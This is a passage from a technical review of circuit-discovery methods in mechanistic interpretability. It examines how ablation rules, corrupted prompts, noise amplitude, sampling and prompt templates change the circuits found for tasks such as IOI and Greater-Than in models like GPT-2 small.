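| IOI | Resample instead of mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| IOI | Ablate at every token position instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| IOI | Use more prompts to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Docstring | Use the mean instead of resampling, with edges | Much higher |
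| Docstring | Distinguish between token positions | Much lower |
| Sports | Resample instead of mean | Falls to 0% |

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but got their figure of 87% by ablating nodes. Keeping a node keeps all of its outgoing edges, including those outside the circuit, so ablating edges tests their claim more closely. The edge test removes more of the model, yet under it the circuit's logit difference exceeded the full model's. Some of the extra edges kept in the node test presumably reduce that difference.

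A mean taken over too few prompts does not fully average out the effect of the names. Head B from the example has a true mean of 0, but its mean over $n$ random prompts typically differs from 0 by about $2/\sqrt{n}$. This error is 0.76 for 7 prompts, roughly the number per template in the original IOI test, and 0.2 for 100. It slightly favours one of the answers.

The sports result shows the difference between removing information and inserting the wrong information. The model chooses among football, baseball and basketball, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about the same accuracy. In the resampling test, the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling the whole model gives 0%. The circuit also scores 0%, because the rest of the network now promotes a wrong sport. This doesn't refute the original claim, because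 the original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

The direction of patching also affects these tests. Denoising puts the circuit's clean values into a corrupted run, so clean information can leave the circuit through edges that don't belong to it. Noising everything outside the circuit during a clean run keeps clean information inside the circuit, so only this test checks whether the circuit's own edges are enough.

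### Does the ablation rule define the task?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* draws a stronger conclusion from these results: "The ablation partly determines the task." If this is right, a set of prompts has no correct circuit until someone chooses an ablation rule.

The best evidence comes from X-Proportion, a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", so "y, x, z, x, w" gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model uses the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head only to get each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge leaves this information intact. The circuit therefore needs the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

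The ACDC paper used this model to compare three search methods. Its reference circuit contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the searches used or approximated resampling. None of the three recovered the reference fully. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* replaced the reference with the edges that matter under resampling. It also changed the two node-based methods to work with edges. All three then recovered the new reference perfectly. ACDC had used edges from the start, so the new reference alone accounts for its improvement.

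This makes a strong case for zero ablation over resampling. We know how X-Proportion works, but its circuit still depends on whether tracking position is considered part of the task. The same question arises with Head A in IOI, where the constant signal is that a name comes next.

The ablation rule and the reference prompts together define the task, because a mean depends on the prompts used to compute it. Head A's mean is 3 over IOI prompts, but it could be close to 0 over ordinary text, where the next word is rarely a name. Mean ablation would then remove nearly as much as zero ablation.

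The claim also doesn't explain all of the sensitivity in the re-tests. A mean over 7 prompts and a mean over 100 estimate the same quantity, so the gap between their scores is sampling error, not a difference in the task. The paper itself recommends testing a circuit at the level where it was specified, whether nodes or edges, so that choice isn't open either. Mean ablation and resampling are harder to classify. Both keep what the prompts share, so they test for much the same circuit, but resampling can also push the output towards a particular wrong answer. That push may partly explain the docstring circuit's lower score under resampling.

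### Token positions as the unit of ablation

Most automated searches keep an edge at every token position or at none. But in an IOI sentence, an edge may matter only at the second "John". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result from summing an edge's scores over positions.

An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of 0, so the search discards it despite its large effects. Summing also overrates edges with small effects at every position. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions ranks above an edge that scores 8 at one position and 0 elsewhere.

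Haklay and colleagues measured both errors with EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges twice, once letting opposite signs cancel and once using absolute values, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Rankings made the same way from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. To measure overrating, they compared the sum of the absolute scores with the largest single absolute score. The difference was 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

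The position-aware method gives every component a separate node at each position and also scores the connections through which an attention head moves information between positions. The search can then keep an edge at one position while the ablation rule replaces it at the others. On Greater-Than, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the design, because the ordinary search must keep an edge at every position or at none.

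This works directly only if each position plays the same role in every prompt. For less regular data, Haklay and colleagues label spans of text, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They then add up the scores within each span, so positive and negative scores could still cancel.

The positions a test keeps also affect a circuit's score. The docstring circuit came with a list of the positions where each component matters. It scored poorly when the test kept the components only at those positions, so they probably matter at other positions too. A test that kept the components at every position would not have revealed this.

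### Fitting the replacement value

All the rules so far can do more damage than removing information would. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Suppose a model relies on one head to choose between two answers and is always certain. Without the head's information, it should give each answer a probability of 0.5, so deletion alone causes a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the other answer, the model becomes certain of the wrong one, and spoofing makes the divergence infinite.

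Optimal ablation is meant to reduce spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower expected loss. Any such replacement is either a fixed constant or one drawn at random, and the expected loss of a random draw is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than that of the best constant. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so they may not reach the exact minimum. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is already optimal, so the optimal constant would be 3 for head A and 0 for head B.

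Ablating single components with the optimal constant gave an average loss of 0.0035, about an eighth of the average loss from matched corrupted prompts. For the median component, however, the optimal loss was 89% of the corrupted-prompt loss. The two rules therefore give similar losses on a typical component, and a minority of components must account for most of the gap between the averages.

When optimal ablation is applied to whole circuits, each node gets one constant, which all of its ablated edges share. The best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit. Recomputing them for every candidate circuit would be too slow for ACDC or EAP, so Li and Janson train the constants and the edge masks together. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the resulting circuits had 32% lower loss than circuits found and evaluated with matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower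 than with values from random prompts. The gaps were wider for smaller circuits. A researcher could therefore report a smaller circuit at the same loss by switching to optimal ablation.

The ablation rule also changes how the hand-found IOI circuit compares with automated ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-found one. Under the other rules, automated searches found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson take the smaller gap as support for optimal ablation, because careful manual work should have found the important components. This support is weak, because fitted constants could also narrow the gap by compensating for whatever the hand-found circuit lacks.

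The ablation rule can also change how sharply a search locates an effect. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts like those Zhang and Nanda used. They ablated the subject, then restored five adjacent attention layers at a time at the last token. When they replaced the subject with a fitted constant, the best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, and the middle groups, centred around layers 15 to 23, recovered an average of 1.7%. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the best group recovered 20.2% and those middle groups an average of 7.0%.

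The main objection to optimal ablation is that its constants are trained, which may help the circuit do something that the full model doesn't do. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants could activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. However, the model does have spare mechanisms for IOI, a task they study. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes eight backup name movers, heads that mainly take over after an ablation removes the primary ones.

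A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is replaced with constants chosen to minimise the loss. It does not show that the full model normally relies on that circuit. Fitting constants to random subgraphs of the same size would help to test whether it does. If those subgraphs also reached a low loss, the constants would explain much of the circuit's performance.

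### Grading a circuit under another rule

A circuit can also become dependent on the ablation rule used to find it. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removes edges from a model and trains a small set of added weights to restore its original outputs, which concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. Removed edges take their values from a corrupted prompt. Senthil Kumar rejects setting them to zero because that makes it hard to tell whether an edge mattered or the model was just in an unfamiliar state.

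Some of the docstring circuits failed when mean values replaced the corrupted ones. Circuits with budgets of 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and 512 edges in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while one with a budget of 512 edges in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Because these circuits come from different models, the range from 0.00 to 0.92 isn't the effect of the rule on any one circuit. With corrupted values, docstring circuits in the same models scored between 0.97 and 1.00 at the sizes the method selected.

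In the 2024 re-test, by contrast, mean ablation raised the docstring circuit's edge-level score. Mean ablation is therefore not always the more lenient rule. The search that produced the 2026 circuits filled every removed edge with corrupted values, and the added weights were trained to work with those values. A mean may be a milder replacement in general but still differ from the values used in that training.

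The added weights don't fully explain the sensitivity to the ablation rule, because circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when the search had removed a comparable share of edges. Senthil Kumar found that the unmodified models' circuits that held up under other rules generally kept most of the graph, which left few removed edges for the rule to fill with replacement values.

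## How the choice of corrupted prompt changes the circuit

Patching an activation changes a run only if the replacement differs from the original value. The EAP score, for example, multiplies the slope of the loss by $z'_u - z_u$, the difference between node $u$'s outputs on the two prompts. If the outputs are the same, the node's edges score zero, however much the model relies on them. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore limits which parts of the model a search can find.

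*How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation locates those that track the language, but may miss those that recall the fact if both runs use the same ones. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the components that determine which fact about the landmark to recall.

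### One IOI prompt under several corruptions

In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared and write the position of its first appearance. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. *MIB* explains that the S-inhibition heads carry both a token signal for which name to avoid and a position signal for where that name first appeared.

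The table shows which information each corruption changes in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A component that carries only unchanged information can't show an effect. Real heads mix these kinds of information, so the table is a simplification.

| Corruption | Names in order | Right answer | That a name recurs | Where it first stood | Which name to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
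| Change the repeated name to the other one | Mary, John, Mary | John | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Exchange the two names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | John | Same | Same | Differs |
| Exchange only the first two names | John, Mary, John | Mary | Same | Differs | Same |
| Use a third name for the repeated one | Mary, John, Sally | None | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | Differs | Differs | Differs |
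| Use an unrelated sentence | – | Unrelated | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Add strong noise to the second "John" | Mary, John, ? | None | Differs | Differs | Differs |

The first three corruptions all leave a repeated name in the sentence, so patching with them can't reveal a component that only detects repetition. *how to think about activation patching* similarly notes that when the names are swapped, both runs use the IOI circuit, only on different names. Adding "Sally" removes the repetition but leaves "Mary" and "John" available to copy. Using three unrelated names changes those as well. Wang and colleagues chose this last design because ordinary IOI sentences always contain a repeated name, and they wanted to remove that clue too.

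Changing only the names in a prompt preserves its grammar and the expectation that a name comes next. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated sentence reveals the components responsible for both, but doesn't separate them from the components that do everything else. The tokens may also no longer line up, since the tenth token might be a name in one sentence and a verb in the other. Rai and colleagues therefore keep both prompts the same length and change only the cue that determines the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

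Exchanging only the first two names leaves "Mary" as the right answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit-discovery toolkit, reserves such answer-preserving changes for testing finished circuits. It logs a warning or an error if a user searches with them, on the grounds that they give no information for scoring edges. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but the position signal in IOI looks like an exception. On the corrupted prompt, the S-inhibition heads signal that the first position is the one to avoid. Inserting that signal into the clean run should steer the name movers away from "Mary", which comes first there, and so lower the logit difference. Individual edges could then have large scores even though the two full runs give the same answer.

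### A changed activation can still show no effect

Zhang and Nanda also tried changing the first two names and keeping the third, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using logit difference as the metric and restoring one head at a time, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. When they instead changed the repeated name to the other name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

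The absence of the S-inhibition heads is surprising, because the "Alice and Bob" prompt has no repeated name, which should change what these heads write. The direction of patching probably explains their absence. Restoring an S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from "John", but the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary" for them to copy, whereas restoring a name mover inserts "Mary" directly. Noising the same pair of prompts might well detect the S-inhibition heads, since the clean run contains both names.

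### Greater-Than, and what counts as the behaviour

For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the usual corruption changes 1517 to 1501, which barely constrains the answer because almost any ending is later. This corruption can reveal components that read "17" and favour larger numbers, but not components that recognise a range of dates or expect two more digits, because those behave the same way on both prompts.

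Changing 1517 to 1541 is a narrower test because only the endings from 18 to 41 switch from right to wrong. A component that rules out very early endings, such as 05, may therefore not show up. Using an unrelated sentence as the corrupted prompt would also reveal the components that make the model predict a number. Adding noise to "17" removes the start year without supplying another one.

The corrupted prompt affects how a circuit is scored as well as how it is found, because the circuit has to reproduce the change in the model's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, going from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table" shifts probability from plural verbs to singular ones. With "The pen on the table" as the corrupted prompt, there would be almost no shift. Two circuits with a faithfulness of 0.85 may therefore have reproduced different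 changes if their corrupted prompts differed.

### Token replacement against Gaussian noise

Meng and colleagues popularized Gaussian noise in 2022, when they used it to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. It requires no second prompt, because the researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Token replacement instead swaps the key tokens for related ones of the same length, such as the name of another landmark.

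Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement in 2023 on five tasks. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which token replacement barely showed. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement, regardless of how many adjacent layers they restored together. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

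On IOI, the results from noise and token replacement differed more with KL divergence than with logit difference. With logit difference, noise detected the same seven heads as token replacement plus a duplicate token head. With KL divergence, noise missed two of the seven, including the only name mover that token replacement had found. It also marked head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

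On Greater-Than with logit difference, noise found eight heads, including three of the five that token replacement found. Zhang and Nanda's description of the two sets as "mostly disjoint" is therefore a little strong. On the docstring task, noise again gave a longer and messier list, but the two heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt appeared under both corruptions and all three metrics.

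Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states that never arose in training, and so breaks the mechanism they want to study. On clean IOI prompts, the name mover heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After token replacement, the heads attended to the new right answer in the same way, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 under noise.

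They call this evidence tentative. The split attention is the weaker part, because attention should also split on a normal prompt with "Sally" as the third name, which gives the model no reason to prefer "Mary" or "John". The failed recovery is stronger evidence, but it lacks a comparison with "Sally" prompts. If restoring the S-inhibition heads worked on those prompts but failed under noise, the likely cause would be the noise itself rather than the missing repetition.

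They recommend using token replacement where possible and noise only when no suitable replacement exists. Researchers have mostly done so since. *How to use and interpret activation patching* reported in 2024 that few researchers still used noise, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt anything. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer.

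### Weak and strong noise

Adding noise also requires choosing an amplitude. Méloux and colleagues tested nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. For each, they ran the search with different noise samples and measured the Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. The relative spread of that index was greatest at an amplitude of about 0.2.

Weak and strong corruptions can rank components differently even without randomness. Suppose a corruption of size $d$ changes head A's output by $2d$, up to a maximum of 1, and head B's output by $d$ with no maximum. Head A ranks first at $d = 0.1$, where the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, but head B ranks first at $d = 5$, where they are 1 and 5. A weak corruption measures how sensitive the model is to small changes around the clean prompt, where it probably still gives the right answer, while a strong one measures what the model loses when the token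 becomes unreadable.

This suggests an explanation for the peak. At a medium amplitude, some noise samples may leave the answer intact while others destroy it, so the search would return a mix of two kinds of circuit. At low or high amplitudes, the samples should have more similar effects. Méloux and colleagues did not test this.

The statistic is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it can rise because overlap varies more or because mean overlap falls. If the standard deviation stays at 0.08 while the mean falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the coefficient doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. A peak at an amplitude of 0.2 therefore does not mean that overlap is lowest there. The coefficient also doesn't measure how much a circuit found at amplitude 0.01 shares with one found at amplitude 5, which would test more directly whether the amplitude changes the circuit. The peak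 amplitude of 0.2 shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models, because their embeddings may have a different scale.

### Should a mechanism survive a change of corruption?

Méloux and colleagues say that varying the amplitude changes "the experimental question". On this view, two corruptions can produce different circuits without either being wrong. For example, three papers corrupt multiple-choice exam questions differently, so they shouldn't be expected to find the same circuit. *MIB* included corrupted prompts that changed the option labels from letters to numbers. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits found this way mostly contain edges for matching labels, and few for recalling facts or reasoning about the choices. *Query Circuits* used a different corruption and found edges that connect the question to the choices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reorders the choices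 so that the right answer gets a different label.

The opposing view is that a real mechanism should survive a reasonable change of corruption. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) supports this with a study of how a protein language model recognises repeated stretches of amino acids. It compared four corruptions, including masking and substitution with biologically similar amino acids. The circuits from full substitution were smaller and lay largely inside the circuits from the other corruptions. They also kept high faithfulness when tested under corruptions that normally gave larger circuits. The paper concludes that the choice of corruption affects a circuit's compactness more than its mechanism.

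Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea of causation behind patching to David Lewis's theory of counterfactual dependence. An event E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In a network, "had C not occurred" has no meaning until someone specifies what happens instead, which researchers do by choosing a corrupted prompt.

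Mueller's main concern is that such dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have lived anyway. Swapping the first two names in the IOI prompt works the same way. The swap changes the position signal, and the answer depends on that signal, yet the answer is still "Mary". A researcher who compared only the two answers would conclude that position doesn't matter.

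A narrow set of prompts can also hide causes that duplicate each other. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help the model name a country. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, removing only one of the neurons may change little. Prompts from other domains could separate their effects. He recommends using more varied data, and denoising as well as noising. He concedes that nobody has yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where the effects of similar causes usually add up and remain detectable.

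The two views conflict less than they seem to, because their best examples vary different things. The protein corruptions all disrupt the same cue, the repeat, while the multiple-choice corruptions disrupt different cues. It is fair to expect a circuit to stay the same when "Alice" replaces "Sally", since both remove the same information from the IOI prompt, but not when "Mary" replaces "Sally", which restores the repetition. Changes in noise amplitude fall between these cases. Two amplitudes that both make the name unreadable should give similar circuits, and a large difference between those circuits would count against the method. An amplitude that leaves the name readable removes too little information for a fair comparison.

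## How the sample and wording of the prompts change the circuit

A dataset of IOI prompts is a sample from a generator that could have drawn other names, places or opening clauses. Each edge's score varies a little from prompt to prompt. A search selects edges by their average scores, so the circuit can change with the sample even if the metric, ablation rule and type of corruption stay the same.

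### Edge importance as an average

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. The target is the expected score of an edge over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompt pairs that make up the task:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e; x, x')] .$$

A search estimates this from the mean over $n$ prompts. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, this sample mean typically misses $\mu_e$ by about $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$. As a share of the mean, this error depends on the coefficient of variation, $\mathrm{CV}_e = \sigma_e/|\mu_e|$:

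$$\text{relative error of the sample mean} \approx \frac{\mathrm{CV}_e}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

An edge with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, measured on 100 prompts, has a typical error of 5%. This error matters mainly when another edge has nearly the same score. Suppose two edges have true means of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit can include only one of them. If their errors are independent, the wrong edge ranks first about 23% of the time with 100 prompts. If the coefficient is 1.5, the wrong edge ranks first about 40% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, both error rates fall below 1%.

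Méloux and colleagues measured the coefficient by computing the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. The coefficient was often about 0.5 with these exact scores and often above 1 with EAP's gradient estimates. The paper is inconsistent about which task the exact scores cover. According to the text, they cover only IOI, but the caption of the main figure lists Greater-Than and refers to an appendix for IOI. The limitations section names both tasks, so they probably computed exact scores for both.

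The exact scores vary because the model depends on an edge more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. A larger sample gives a more accurate average but doesn't reduce this spread. EAP's scores generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact scores, but their mean was lower by a larger proportion, which made EAP's coefficient higher. The paper attributes the higher coefficient to approximation noise, though a systematic underestimate of the mean could also contribute.

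### Resampling, new datasets and paraphrases

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples when only one sample is available. It draws $n$ prompts with replacement from a dataset of $n$ prompts, so some appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. Running the search on many resamples gives a set of circuits to compare.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 resamples for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. They measured the Jaccard index and circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

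They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts because those prompts are so simple, so their published averages don't all cover the same tasks. The last two columns below use only the five model-task combinations that went through all three tests.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index, as published | Mean circuit error, as published | Jaccard index, shared combinations | Circuit error, shared combinations |
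|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A circuit error of 0.440 means that the average bootstrap circuit disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts. For IOI in the two Llama models, the errors were 0.66 and 0.69. Circuits with errors this high don't reproduce the behaviour, so their disagreement with one another is only weak evidence about whether the behaviour has a stable mechanism.

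The circuits were probably also very small. In the same paper's comparison of search settings, EAP-IG circuits with almost the same errors had 7 edges for IOI in both Llama models and about 20 in GPT-2 small. Two 7-edge circuits that share 4 edges have a Jaccard index of 0.40, close to the bootstrap averages of 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the index was 1.00, but that circuit seems to have had only one edge.

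GPT-2 small on IOI is the most informative case because its bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their mean Jaccard index was 0.67, so if they had about 20 edges each, a typical pair shared about 16. The circuits were still unstable, but much less so than the overall average suggests.

The bootstrap error is also oddly high compared with the other results. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, though resampling a dataset should change the circuit about as much as drawing a new one of the same size. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the two tests probably differed in something else, such as the size of the datasets or of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but the table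 can't support that unless the other settings match.

For GPT-2 small, the distribution of Jaccard values sometimes had more than one peak. The search may alternate between distinct circuits, or the peaks may come from a few borderline edges, since two small circuits have a noticeably lower Jaccard value when only one includes such an edge than when both do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

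### Changing only the names

In a more controlled test, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied only the names in the IOI prompts. Replacing "John" and "Mary" with "Alice" and "Bob", for example, leaves the template and the required reasoning unchanged. The EAP circuits still diverged, and their overlap fell as the circuits included more edges. EAP always gives the same circuit for the same prompts and edge budget, so the differences must come from the names.

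The paper takes this as evidence against a single IOI mechanism, because the circuit for such a mechanism should not depend on who is in the sentence. But a stable core with a noisy remainder would also make the overlap fall as the edge budget grows. Suppose the same 50 edges always rank first and the order of the rest is random. Two circuits are then identical at a budget of 50, but at 200 they share only the 50 core edges and about one other, so their Jaccard index is about 0.15. The overlap must eventually rise again, reaching 1 when both circuits contain the whole graph.

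The test is therefore good evidence that many of EAP's lower-ranked edges depend on the particular names, but weaker evidence about the highest-ranked ones. Even though the choice of names is irrelevant to the task, it can also change how the model processes a prompt, for instance because some names are much more common in its training data.

### Templates with almost separate circuits

Changing a prompt's template can affect the circuit much more than changing the names within it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) pointed out that researchers had seldom tested circuits on prompt formats other than the original.

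Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They scored edges with CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that overlapped substantially within themselves and almost not at all with each other. They also found circuits that depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less secure, because even circuits of 6,000 edges missed the faithfulness target used for the other cases.

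The agreement templates differ in more than wording, because different nouns control the verb. The verb agrees with the first noun after "The keys from the cabinets" and with the second after "The keys that the guard". The corrupted prompt changes whichever noun controls the verb, so the search follows information from a different place in the sentence. This may partly explain the difference between the two groups. It may also help explain why Méloux and colleagues, who left this task out and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, found high overlap between paraphrases.

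Wu and colleagues also ran one prompt through the circuit found for another. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. The prompt's own circuit gave the right form 0.07 more, but the first prompt's circuit gave it 0.22 less.

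They interpret this as a circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction. A simpler explanation is that the borrowed circuit had almost no effect. The edges outside it held values from "The teachers the parents", which takes the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would also leave the model favouring that form. The transfer mostly worked in the reverse direction, where the teachers circuit gave 0.26 on the senators prompt, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

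### How averaging can hide every template's circuit

Most searches average over several templates. When the templates use different edges, this averaging can affect which edges are selected. In a small example, the search chooses two of six edges for the circuit.

| Edges | Score on template 1 | Score on template 2 | Average over equal numbers of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
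| B1 and B2 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| C1 and C2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Template 1 alone gives a circuit of edges A1 and A2, and template 2 alone gives B1 and B2. Averaging over both templates gives C1 and C2, which are not in the circuit for any single prompt. Raising the budget to six edges includes all of them, but on each template two of the edges have no effect.

The result also depends on the mix of templates. If more than four sevenths of the prompts come from template 1, the A edges overtake the C edges. In a random sample of 20 prompts, one template or the other exceeds that share about half the time. A bootstrap over the pooled prompts would then make the circuit look unstable, even though every edge has the same score on every prompt within a template. This is a good reason to test resampling separately for each template, as Wu and colleagues did. They found that circuits within a template were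 highly similar in most cases.

Pooling prompts can also make an edge look necessary. IOI prompts come in two name orders, labeled with A for the right answer and B for the repeated name. "Mary and John … John" is ABBA and "John and Mary … John" is BABA, where the final A is the answer, "Mary". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy on IOI by themselves. With all three excluded, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the pooled prompts. On ABBA or BABA prompts alone, the same restricted search found accurate circuits with less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

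The paper concludes that the three edges seem essential only because IOI mixes two templates. However, separating the templates also makes the task easier. If every prompt is ABBA, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can copy that name without detecting which name is repeated. When the templates are mixed, copying the first name gives the right answer only on the ABBA half. The circuits found on a single template may therefore solve a simpler problem than IOI.

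### Tracing one prompt at a time

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single forward pass, without a corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head it reaches, it traces what makes the head attend from one token to another.

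ACC++ splits an attention head's query-key matrix, which determines which tokens the head attends to, into separate directions. Each earlier component's output along one direction is a candidate signal. The method estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes the largest contributors until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the trace continues from the components that produced them.

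Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and the two name orders. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index. They conclude that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model", but the grouping was different in each of the three models:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into an ABBA family and a BABA family, and wording made no clear further division.
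- Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, had more and smaller families, which followed the wording.
- Gemma-2 2B showed only a weak tendency to separate by name order. Circuits from the same template were hardly closer to one another than to circuits from the whole dataset.

An earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), reported subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues propose that these differences arise because name mover head 9.9 uses different signals to find the right name in each family. In BABA prompts, four heads mark the answer as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts the answer comes first, so that signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues interpreted these signals with help from a language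 model, and they call the interpretations suggestive.

In mGPT, a multilingual model, name order mattered more than language. IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language.

"No single circuit" is a stricter claim here than it would be for EAP, because two circuits that use the same edge count as different if their signals on that edge lie along different directions. The families were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only nodes or edges, so some of the variation is in the signals sent between heads. A description at the level of whole heads, like the one by Wang and colleagues, could still cover both name orders.

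### From tasks to prompt families

Both groups reject the assumption that one task has one circuit, but they draw different conclusions. Franco and colleagues want to explain families of similar prompts rather than whole tasks. They trace a circuit for each prompt, group similar ones into families, and represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This circuit always comes from a real prompt, so it can't be an artefact of averaging, as C1 and C2 are.

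Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that finding a comprehensive task circuit "may be an unattainable goal", because there is no limit to the number of templates that can express a task. If so, an intervention that works on the tested templates may fail on others. They also consider it a shortcoming when a model needs several procedures for one task, because it has compressed the task less well than a person has. A person can solve every IOI prompt the same way, by finding the names, removing the repeated one and giving the other.

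Even when a task has unlimited templates, its circuits may fall into only a few groups. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for 15 wordings and two name orders fell into two families, and the agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found also formed two groups rather than one per template. A few representative circuits might therefore cover the task in models like GPT-2 small. This may not work for Gemma-2 2B, whose circuits did not form clear families by template.

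The disagreement is about whether the number of families levels off as researchers add templates. Researchers could test this by defining the families from ten of the fifteen wordings and checking whether prompts in the other five fit into them. The prompts would probably fit in GPT-2 small, but many might need new families in Pythia-160M.

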